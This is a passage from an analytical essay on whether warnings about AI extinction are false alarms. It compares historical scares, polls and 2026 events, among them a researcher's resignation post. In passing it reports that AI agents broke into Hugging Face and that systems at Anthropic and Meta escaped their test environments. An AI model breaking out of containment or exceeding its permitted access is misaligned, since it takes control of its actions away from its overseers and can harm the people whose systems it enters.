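| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and a maize disease that led the US government to have too much maize planted in 1971. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and that false alarms are much rarer than missed dangers.

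In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) thinks a review of false alarms is an excellent idea but objects to how Hansen and Tickner sorted the cases. He says they called many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm, in one case relying on an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow. This method could count a nonexistent risk as real, which may be why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

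A commentary by the Scientific Alliance on the Cambridge Network website points out that, under this definition, a scare counts as a false alarm only if a government acts on it. The definition is reasonable in a study of regulation, but it makes the result much less relevant to public warnings. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine. No government restricted the vaccine, so the scare is among the 11 unregulated cases, although it was false and frightened people into a harmful decision.

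If we count all 11 unregulated cases as false alarms, the total rises from 4 to 15, or 17 percent of the list. If the 32 uncertain cases were all false alarms too, the total would be 47, or 53 percent. Both totals are probably too high, because the unregulated cases include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. But some of the uncertain cases have become less uncertain since 2013. For instance, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

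These figures don't measure how often warnings prove false. The list contains only warnings that somebody had called false, and the agency chose most of its other cases because governments had acted too late, so comparing the two collections can't show which mistake is more common. The list does show that people who dismiss warnings can be badly wrong, because the alleged false alarms include damage to the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

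### The swine flu that did not spread

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory illness, refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control found swine flu in samples from him and three other recruits. *The New Flu*, the opening chapter of a 1978 study by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, explains why this worried experts. They believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, and nobody under 50 had antibodies from an earlier infection. The last two pandemics had come in 1957 and 1968, and many experts expected one about every eleven years, on what the study calls "rather scanty evidence".

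Officials agreed to avoid publicity until they knew more. Days later, the Center held a press conference because it feared leaks. One television network showed photographs of people wearing masks in 1918. Staff at the Center later complained that the press had harped on 1918, though their own briefing had mentioned it. By March, investigators had found thirteen sick men, one death and up to 500 infected recruits, all at Fort Dix. The Center's advisers called a pandemic "a possibility", and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

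The request seems reasonable based on a break-even calculation. The 1968 pandemic, the milder of the previous two, had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. If the vaccine prevented all the harm from a similar pandemic, spending $135 million would be worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above 3.5 percent. If it prevented half the harm, the chance would have to be above 7 percent. This calculation leaves out side effects, which would raise the threshold, and the possibility of a pandemic as bad as the one in 1918, which would lower it.

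One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. According to Hansen and Tickner, Center director David Sencer and a few others rejected this during a coffee break because distributing the vaccine would take too long, and the full committee never really discussed it. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. The experiment was small, but it was a reason to take storage more seriously.

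The virus never spread, but more than 40 million people had the injection. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. About one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000 developed it, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials halted the campaign, the government paid $83 million in compensation, and a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

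Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the campaign in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, arguing that the benefits would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome if the flu had come. Sencer is not a neutral witness, but this is correct, and blaming him only because no pandemic came would be outcome bias. He and Millar do regret that the president announced the campaign himself, because it made the decision look political and because they think a presidential initiative is harder to change or stop. Congress's auditors later advised the department to set points in advance at which it would formally reconsider such a programme. A law on AI could include the same safeguard by requiring legislators to renew a restriction or let it lapse.

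### Reassurance before an earthquake

Officials in the Italian city of L'Aquila made the opposite mistake in 2009. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting a large earthquake from radon gas measurements. Most seismologists reject his method, and an earthquake he had reportedly expected in Sulmona, some 50 kilometres away, did not happen. Officials accused him of spreading alarm.

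On 31 March, the government's commission on major risks met in L'Aquila for about an hour. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, said scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested people should relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Families in L'Aquila had traditionally gone outside after strong tremors, and some relatives said victims had stayed in bed that night because of the reassurance.

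In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge faulted them for a superficial assessment of the risk that falsely reassured people, though many people abroad thought the court had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

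Small tremors make a large earthquake more likely, but usually only raise the probability from tiny to small. In 2010 the seismologists Thomas van Stiphout, Stefan Wiemer and Warner Marzocchi combined such probabilities with the costs of acting on them, and found that evacuation was rarely worth its cost and that precautions should focus on the weakest buildings. An honest announcement could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but likelier than usual, and that people in fragile old houses might prefer to sleep elsewhere. Each family could then have decided whether to spend the night in the car based on the condition of its own house.

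Giuliani's poor method was a good reason to ignore his predictions, but not to conclude that there was no danger. Similarly, refuting a bad argument that AI will kill everyone by 2030 does not show that AI is safe.

### The computer problem of the year 2000

Many computer programs in the 1990s stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. People feared that banks, hospitals and power stations would stop working, and some feared plane crashes or accidental missile launches. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs, by common estimates. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a false alarm.

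The Y2K fault was real, and programmers had spent years repairing it. A few instances that they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome. But this doesn't show that the repairs prevented a collapse. For that, we need to know what happened where people made few repairs.

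The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries that had spent little on the Y2K problem, and the many small firms that had waited to fix faults as they appeared, had few serious failures. This evidence is imperfect, because some of these countries depended less on old computers and everyone benefited when the big software companies corrected their products. Still, if the wilder predictions had been right, the unprepared should have suffered much more than they did. The warnings about faulty programs were correct, but the predictions that civilisation would collapse were probably false alarms, and some of the money spent on preparation was wasted.

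Programmers in the 1990s knew when the Y2K bug would cause failures, why it would and how to fix it, so governments were fairly confident of success before the date arrived. Nobody knows any of these things about the danger from superintelligence. An AI warning would also be harder to judge afterwards. If every country halted AI development and no catastrophe followed, people could not tell whether the halt had been necessary, because no country would have carried on without one.

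### GPT-2

The best-known alleged false alarm from the AI industry is OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a model that could continue a text with unusually fluent paragraphs. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version. It said people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, and called its decision an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two young computer scientists had built their own copy with about $50,000 of computing.

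People seem to have done little harm with GPT-2 after its full release in November, so they would probably have done little if they had received it in February. The warning was close to a false alarm about GPT-2, but it was merely early about language models in general, because criminals now use better ones for fraud and impersonation.

OpenAI had not mentioned extinction, so the episode is almost no evidence about that risk. The precaution was also a small burden, delaying researchers by nine months at most, and it gave outside groups time to study how people might misuse the model. It may have done the most harm to OpenAI's credibility. Journalists turned the company's list of possible misuses into headlines about a machine "too dangerous to release", and a company that withholds a more capable model now has to convince people who remember that episode.

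### A century of prophecies

Some critics think the long record of failed prophecies discredits the one about AI. Palladium gives a detailed version of this argument. It finds that popular fear of technology destroying civilisation began only after the First World War. Victorians discussed what would happen when the coal ran out, but the question hardly troubled the public. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. That war killed about 7 percent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, but civilisation survived.

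*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the zoologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added warnings about pollution and the exhaustion of resources. Palladium notes that when one explanation for a predicted disaster failed, people often adopted another. Fear of worldwide radiation gave way to fear of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun. This suggests that some people believed in the disaster first and looked for a mechanism afterwards. Anyone who hears a warning about AI should consider whether it arose in the same way.

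But several of these prophecies did not simply fail. Baldwin was right about what bombers would do to cities, though he overestimated their effect on civilisation. Palladium itself says that wealthy countries cleaned up their air and rivers by making industry install new equipment, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Those harms were real, and people reduced them. Nuclear weapons still exist, so a warning of nuclear war that gave no date can't have failed yet. Ehrlich's prediction is the clearest failure, because he gave a date and it passed without the famine he described.

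The argument also depends on the reference class, the past cases with which we compare a new one. The investor Sarah Guo has said that everything from trains to electricity was once considered the end of the world, but there is little evidence of that. People did fear local harm. Victorian doctors worried that the speed and shaking of trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 feared overhead wires, which really were dangerous, after one killed a repairman in public.

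A closer comparison is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Plaintiffs in a 2008 lawsuit claimed that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists examined the idea and agreed that there was no danger, and the machine has run safely. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI, as the AI Impacts survey shows.

If we count only predictions of extinction that a large share of the relevant experts took seriously, there are hardly any past cases. The record of failed prophecies then doesn't count against the AI warning, but it can't support the warning either. People who say that AI is unlike earlier technologies such as trains need evidence about AI.

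### Why survival is weak evidence

Defenders of AI warnings also reply that nobody would be alive to record human extinction. Whether the risk of extinction over the past century was 1 percent or 50 percent, anyone looking back will find that humanity survived. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias an "anthropic shadow".

The philosopher John Leslie told a story that weakens this reply. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to dismiss his survival as uninformative. He should suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, survival was about twice as likely with a 1 percent risk as with a 50 percent risk, so on Leslie's reasoning, the fact that we survived roughly doubles the odds that the risk was 1 percent. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is right.

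Survivors can learn from smaller disasters. A technology with a high chance of killing everyone would probably also cause accidents that killed many people but not all, and historians could count those. The absence of such accidents is better evidence of safety than humanity's survival alone, but this doesn't apply to technologies that don't exist yet, such as superintelligence.

### What a run of false alarms shows

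Suppose experts warn of five unrelated disasters and give each a 10 percent chance. If they are right, the chance that none of the five happens is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. If they exaggerated and the true chance of each was 1 percent, the chance that none happens is 95 percent. Five false alarms are therefore likely in both cases and are only weak evidence that the experts exaggerated.

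| | No disaster after 5 warnings | No disaster after 20 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of each is 10% | 59% | 12% |
| True chance of each is 1% | 95% | 82% |

Twenty false alarms are much stronger evidence that the experts exaggerated, because they are nearly seven times as likely if the experts did so than if they didn't. A listener might start out thinking that the true chance is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent. She would then give the first warning a 5.5 percent chance of coming true. After five false alarms, she should give the next warning about a 4.4 percent chance, and after twenty, about 2.2 percent. She has good reason to trust the experts less, but any precaution worth taking against a 2 percent risk is still justified.

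The calculation assumes that the disasters are independent and that the experts judge all of them equally well. Twenty people who warn about the same disaster provide only one test. Ehrlich's mistakes about famine also show little about a computer scientist's judgement of AI, unless both made the same kind of error.

The twentieth century's failed predictions of disaster count heavily against people who sounded certain, but only a little against people who said 10 percent. If someone gave each of five independent disasters a 90 percent chance and none happened, their estimates implied only a 1 in 100,000 chance of that. As an argument against AI warnings, this record works best against people who are sure that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, though even they can reply that their prediction is untested because nobody has built a superintelligence.

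### Whether listeners stop believing

Experts worry about being blamed for a false alarm, but a false alarm may also do harm by making people ignore the next warning. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* includes the claim that the 1976 vaccination campaign caused a lasting backlash against flu vaccination. That is plausible, but people had seen the vaccine do harm as well as the pandemic fail to arrive. Weather warnings provide a cleaner test of this effect because forecasters issue thousands of them.

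About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences between areas, they found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that people there had become slower to take shelter.

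Surveys are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and his colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although they had little idea how common false alarms were in their county. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and reported in 2019 that the local share of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Deaths are stronger evidence than people's accounts of what they did, so false alarms probably do make people less likely to respond in some places, but the effect is not strong enough to appear in every study.

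One false alarm seems to do little damage. In 1996 officials told people on the South Carolina coast to leave before Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. When Hurricane Fran approached weeks later, few residents gave the false alarm as a reason for staying, according to a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter.

Researchers can control the number of false alarms in laboratory experiments. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. People trusted the advice less and followed it less often when it included more false alarms, but the effect was modest. Telling them the probability of frost helped more than slightly reducing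 the number of false alarms.

These studies all concern familiar dangers. People who hear many false tornado warnings also see real tornadoes on the news, which reminds them that the next warning could be true. People who hear warnings of human extinction year after year will never see an example, so false alarms could damage trust in AI warnings more than these studies suggest, though nobody has tested this.

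In a 2023 post on an online forum, a researcher concerned about extinction from AI worried that the campaign to warn the public had succeeded too soon. The researcher thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away. By 2028, the researcher feared, the alarm of 2023 might look as silly as *The Limits to Growth*, just as the real danger was beginning, and politicians who had heeded it would not want to be embarrassed twice. The researcher advised people to say plainly that nobody knew when such AI would exist and that it might well take more than a decade. They should also avoid antagonising researchers who work on AI's present harms, the post added, since those researchers would probably look right in five years.

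Some readers replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would think the subject silly. Another expected people to enjoy useful, apparently harmless systems and conclude that the "doomers" had raised a false alarm. The first prediction has been more accurate so far, since the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation made the subject more prominent in 2026 than in 2023.

The date a warning gives also determines when people can call it a false alarm. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. Coxon's warning says "by the end of the decade", so people can judge it much sooner.

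## What followed the public warnings of 2023 and 2026

It may take decades to learn whether recent warnings about AI were false alarms, but some of their consequences are already visible. Two warnings drew far more attention than the rest: a statement about extinction signed by hundreds of experts in May 2023, and Jacob Coxon's public post resigning from Anthropic in September 2026.

### Twenty-two words

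The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the statement on 30 May 2023. Its only sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the statement was short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and how to prevent them.

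Critics objected to what the statement left out. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI writes that he has met many of the signatories and thinks they mean well, but that they gave "no tangible scenario" for extinction. The centre's website listed eight kinds of risk, and he thought only weapons might kill everyone. Even then, he said, the centre seemed mainly worried about chemical weapons, which are already illegal. That isn't very reassuring, since people who want to commit mass murder ignore such laws. His other complaint, that the statement left readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing they could do about it, is harder to answer.

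Goudarzi asked why companies kept improving a technology they feared, since AI, unlike a tsunami, has makers who could stop. She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused the signatories of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Opinion of the warning in the British AI industry ranged from "fully justified" to "premature", according to UKTN's *AI extinction warning* (2023).

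In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had made a much more specific request in an open letter. They asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no major laboratory did.

### Governments and polls after the 2023 statement

That spring, a reporter asked the White House press secretary whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI. The AI researcher Krueger (2023) recalls in *Facing AI extinction* that the press secretary could not suppress her laughter. Officials were much more serious by the autumn. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, who leads the European Commission, quoted the 22-word statement to the European Parliament. In October, President Biden ordered companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China,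 met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that AI could do "catastrophic" harm. They also agreed to support the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio now chairs.

The statement doesn't account for all of the political attention that followed it. US Vice President Kamala Harris and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had each met the heads of leading AI companies earlier in May. The European Union had been working on its AI law since 2021, and ChatGPT had given politicians other reasons to pay attention. Von der Leyen's speech is direct evidence that the statement influenced what officials said, but there is no equally direct evidence that it changed their actions.

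Some of the results did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

The Pew Research Center also found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. It was still about 50 percent in 2025. Tens of millions of people tried chatbots during those eight months of increase, so the rise can't be attributed to the one-sentence statement alone. In June 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. But agreeing takes little effort, and internet searches for "AI extinction" were rare even at their peak that spring.

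### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

He criticised the two companies for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him saying that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the danger, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected every rival to be less responsible. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman) reports that he predicted systems that could "hack anything"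 and "acquire real power and resources". He also called entering this race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's chat channels (The Washington Times, 2026).

His claims were narrower than many headlines suggested. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call it fake. He says in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He also thought his colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

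Coxon was warning about where competition would lead, not reporting a specific offence. David Sacks called him a whistleblower and wanted his claims investigated, but Coxon's post contained little that an investigator could check.

### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they can keep any of their shares. Coxon left after four months, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation.

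He kept shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money" but said, "I like money, bro." After people ridiculed him online, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP published in The Standard. The remark made him look less principled, but the shares are poor evidence that he warned people for money, because a law that slowed OpenAI down would probably have lowered their value.

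### Hubinger's reply

On 9 September, Evan Hubinger backed Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". TechSpot reports that he was worried about a superintelligence that might arise when AI improves itself, not about current models.

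Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction received most of the attention, but his remark about the missing plan is better evidence. Nobody can check the estimate, whereas he leads alignment research at Anthropic and is in a good position to know whether the company has a plan. His colleague Samuel Marks gave a similar account, saying that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both remarks give anyone who expects the companies to build a superintelligence a good reason to be concerned, though people who think that is impossible can ignore them.

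### Why this post spread

Coxon's post drew about 171 million views in less than a week, according to Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*, a Vietnamese news report. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", when he left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg asks what had changed, given that the argument was the same.

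His main answer is that the public had turned against the industry. Opposition to data centres first became a majority view around February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Many readers may have shared Coxon's post because they already disliked AI companies.

Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep seeing it, and then repeat it themselves. An early push from a few large accounts can start one. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 171 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

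Axios wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". This is plausible, because a serving team leader at Anthropic is harder to dismiss than someone who has just quit.

### Support, jokes and personal attacks

Other experts and politicians quickly backed Coxon. Hinton supported the warning, and Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the industry needed to slow down. The Next Web reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The singer Sheryl Crow told her followers on Instagram to take Coxon seriously.

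Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warning a "doom loop" and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could limit any harm.

When the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, some replied with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin* relays the report in Albanian. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a safety research company, said people joked partly because the idea that AI would kill everyone had been around in the industry for so long. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated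 because he offered so little detail or proof.

These interviews show that Coxon overgeneralised when he wrote about what "the people building AI" believe, but a few interviews can't show how many of those people disagree with him. Jain's explanation also gives outsiders little comfort, because a familiar danger can still be real.

Other critics attacked Coxon himself. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or at most a few months. The Daily Wire called him neither senior nor highly specialised, complained that news reports left out his short stay, and claimed that he had joined the company already intending to quit. If that claim is true, giving up the shares was a smaller sacrifice than it seemed, because he never expected to keep them. The length of his stay is relevant to his description of Anthropic,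 and reporters should have mentioned it, but it doesn't affect what Hubinger and Marks said about the company.

### A warning without a remedy

In Fortune, Forlini criticized Coxon for not naming a project to shut down, a leader who should resign or a law that would help. She thought that without such details he was more likely to create anxiety than change. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, agreed that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company.

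People can discover a danger without knowing how to remove it, and if they had to propose a law before speaking, the public would hear only from those who understood both AI and legislation. But Coxon could have told readers whom to contact without designing a policy. Other people did so, urging readers to call their legislators. Research on fear appeals suggests that his post might have been more effective if it had explained how calling would help.

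In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the summer's break-ins came from a narrow type of agent that has hacking tools, a model without the usual guardrails, few limits on its actions and days of running time without supervision. He wants companies to stop making this type more powerful. This proposal is specific enough to write into a regulation, and people can support it without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Newport also claims that the companies would lose almost nothing by accepting it. They would probably disagree, because they hope that agents working alone for long periods will automate research.

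On November 19, Coxon joined protesters outside Anthropic's offices who wanted a ban on AI that builds new versions of itself. He told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to build such AI, a request he had not made in his September post, and that "the only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action". He also said that dangerous systems might exist by the end of 2027.

### Polls before and after

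The polls don't show whether Coxon's post changed people's minds. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after the post, and its title suggests a frightened public. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and perhaps about the same poll, reports that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a "moderate risk", which is a much weaker belief than expecting humanity to end.

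Majorities had already expressed similar fears. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey from October 2025, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes one by the magazine The Argument. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports a later poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

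| Date | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | YouGov, 1,770 adults | 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| May and June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 voters | 27% thought extinction from AI likely |
| 8 September 2026 | Coxon's post | |
| Mid-September 2026 | Poll in Common Dreams | 63% feared that AI could end humanity |
| October 2026 | ABC, Post and Ipsos | 33% saw a high risk of extinction |

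Comparing these polls can't show whether the post frightened or reassured people, because the pollsters asked different questions. Someone could select 27 and 63 percent to argue that it frightened them, or 53 and 33 percent to argue that it reassured them. If The Argument asked another 3,000 voters its original question, a change of more than two or three points would probably reflect a real shift in opinion, although other news could still have caused it.

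The Argument also asked voters which issues mattered most to them, and only 6 percent put AI in their top two. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, and only about 2 percent did both. Voters in the larger group aren't necessarily confused, since they may doubt that they can do anything about AI, or they may call extinction "likely" in a survey without believing it the way they believe their rent will go up. In both cases, campaigners who want political action have less support than the headline figures suggest.

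In October, people still worried more about other dangers than about extinction. The ABC poll found that 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65 percent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that, despite the debate about extinction, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Separating the post from the summer's events

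Coxon's post came during a crisis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) links the stronger warnings to the attack on Hugging Face and to recent incidents in which systems at Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments. Events before 8 September, when the post appeared, can't be effects of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Possible effect of Coxon's post? |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No |
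| July | More than 1,000 AI company employees ask the US government for tools to pace AI development | No |
| By early September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | No |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supports slower development and binding rules | No |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Yes |
| 29 September | Technology executives sign an accord at the White House | Yes |
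| Late November | Amodei publishes principles for legislation | Yes |

In his essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement within the industry on the pace of development, and international cooperation. The essay appeared four days after Coxon's post, which may have affected when Amodei published or how many people read him, but probably didn't give him the idea. Employees had already asked for "deliberately pacing" AI in their July letter, and Pachocki had made a similar argument two days before Coxon resigned. Coxon himself wrote that the Hugging Face break-in had made agreements on pace more feasible. Drafts of the essay from before 8 September would help to settle whether the post influenced it.

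The essay also had consequences of its own. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic chose Faculty, a company owned by Accenture, while more than 100 people working in AI signed a letter asking for evaluators who were "meaningfully independent". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the BBC a starting date. Crediting Coxon with this commitment would be a mistake, since his post did not ask for it.

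In Washington, Coxon's influence is clearest in what politicians said. Representative Lori Trahan referred to researchers resigning, and Sacks referred directly to Coxon's claims. But Trahan also mentioned models breaking out of their labs, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were compulsory safeguards and tests, according to Common Dreams. Trump, who had called the warnings a hoax, hosted the executives who signed the accord, and he said they had agreed to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so it is much weaker than what these members of Congress wanted. The public offering that Sacks had wanted to delay went ahead in November.

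It may be impossible to divide the credit for politicians' reaction between Coxon's post and the break-ins. Politicians may have reacted only because frightening incidents had made them receptive and a dramatic resignation then gave them an occasion to speak. If so, there would have been no reaction without both, and no separate share of it can be assigned to Coxon.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

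Some critics say that warnings of extinction can lead to violence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that officers found a manifesto in his bag that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

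The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on a public chat server run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that a blog in his name had discussed extinction and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These reports suggest that he read and talked about the danger, but not that any group directed or encouraged him. His arrest does not establish that he threw the bomb.

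Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry insiders who blamed rhetoric from "doomers". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he could be right, because somebody who believes a company is about to kill everyone has a stronger motive to attack it than somebody who merely dislikes its products. But people also attack executives for other reasons, as when a gunman killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Within two days of the petrol bomb, police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, for shooting at Altman's house.

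If warnings led one listener in 100 million to violence, experiments would almost certainly miss it. A study the size of Hoes and Gilardi's, with 10,800 participants, would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of including such a person. The absence of violence in such studies is therefore not reassuring, and a single attack doesn't show whether warnings make violence more common.

Transformer argues that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. It adds that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect, because climate campaigners seldom tell people that everyone will probably die within a few years.

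Some wording is indefensible whatever the statistics show. Transformer reports that John Sherman, a campaigner, told podcast listeners that people ought to respond to the AI race by burning down the laboratories. The Center for AI Safety had hired him a little over two weeks earlier and parted ways with him when clips surfaced. Sherman said that he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. A listener can respond lawfully to Hubinger's 10 percent figure, for example by writing to a senator, but Sherman's sentence described a crime. Violence would not prevent the danger either, because other companies would keep building AI if one executive died.

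### What two warnings can and cannot prove

The two warnings differ in almost every way that might affect how people respond.

| | The 2023 statement | Coxon's post | Hubinger's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Hundreds of scientists and executives | A researcher who had just resigned | A team leader still at Anthropic |
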